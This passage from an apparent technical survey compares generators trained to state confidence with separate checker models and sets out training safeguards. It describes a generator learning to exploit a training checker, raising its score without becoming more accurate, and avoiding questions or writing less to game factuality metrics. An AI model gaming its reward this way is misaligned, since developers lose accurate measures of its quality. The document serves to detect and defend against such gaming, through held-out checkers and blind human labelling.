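A generator trained to state its own confidence can replace some confidence models. RLCR, which trains a generator this way, matched or beat a separate confidence model of the same size on HotpotQA and on unfamiliar datasets, and it requires running only one model. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the separate model ranked mathematical answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR reached 0.78 after a warm-up on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy in other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

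The separate model also had few advantages in this comparison, because it was no more knowledgeable than the generator and was trained on only one generator's answers. Xiao and colleagues got their best results from more knowledgeable models and from records of several generators. Terven and colleagues' separate selector also beat their trained generators, though it was trained on more questions.

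Training moves much of the second model's work to an earlier stage. LoVeC needs a fact-checker to score its training sentences, and RLCR needs answer keys. A stated confidence also doesn't give the reader a source, so even if a generator learned to put 0.3 beside C2, a citation mapper would still have to find the page about the approach roads.

DeepSeekMath-V2's final generator verifies its own proofs, which shows that one network can do both jobs well after enough training. It learned to verify from a dedicated verifier, a meta-verifier and expert labels, and checking a proof doesn't require outside evidence. Developers have more reason to keep a separate checker for factual answers, because a generator trained on a score can learn to raise that score without becoming more accurate.

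### Safeguards during training

To detect this, the developer should keep at least one checker out of training. The held-out checker should use a different model and, if possible, a different search engine and way of splitting claims. Suppose the training checker's average score rises from 0.70 to 0.90, while the held-out checker's rises only from 0.68 to 0.74. Much of the improvement then probably comes from exploiting the training checker's weaknesses. The developer should also avoid using the held-out checker to choose among dozens of saved versions of the generator, because that would repeat the problem Cobbe and colleagues found with too many candidates.

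People should label a fresh sample of answers from each new version, since old labels cover the old version's mistakes. They should judge whether each answer is true as well as whether its sources support it, without knowing which version wrote it. Part of the sample should be random, to estimate the overall error rate. The rest can be answers on which the two checkers disagree most, because those are likely to show what the generator has learned to exploit.

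The developer also needs to measure what the factuality score leaves out:

- The number of right claims per answer, as well as the share that are right. If the total falls but the number of right claims holds steady, as on the biographies, the generator is dropping mistakes. If both fall, it may be avoiding the question.
- The share of questions it declines, and how many of those it could have answered correctly.
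- How often people prefer its answers to the original generator's. A language model can make most of these comparisons, but people should check some of them, since the judge may have its own preference for long or confident answers.
- Its performance on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and following instructions.

It helps to set limits before training starts. In their work on the contradiction reward, Chen and colleagues decided to stop training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. For training on pairs of better and worse answers, both their team and the one at Meta chose pairs of similar length so that the generator couldn't learn simply to write less.

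The developer should then recalibrate the second model before using it with the new generator. If 90% of the answers it scored at 0.9 were correct before training, a smaller share may be correct afterwards.
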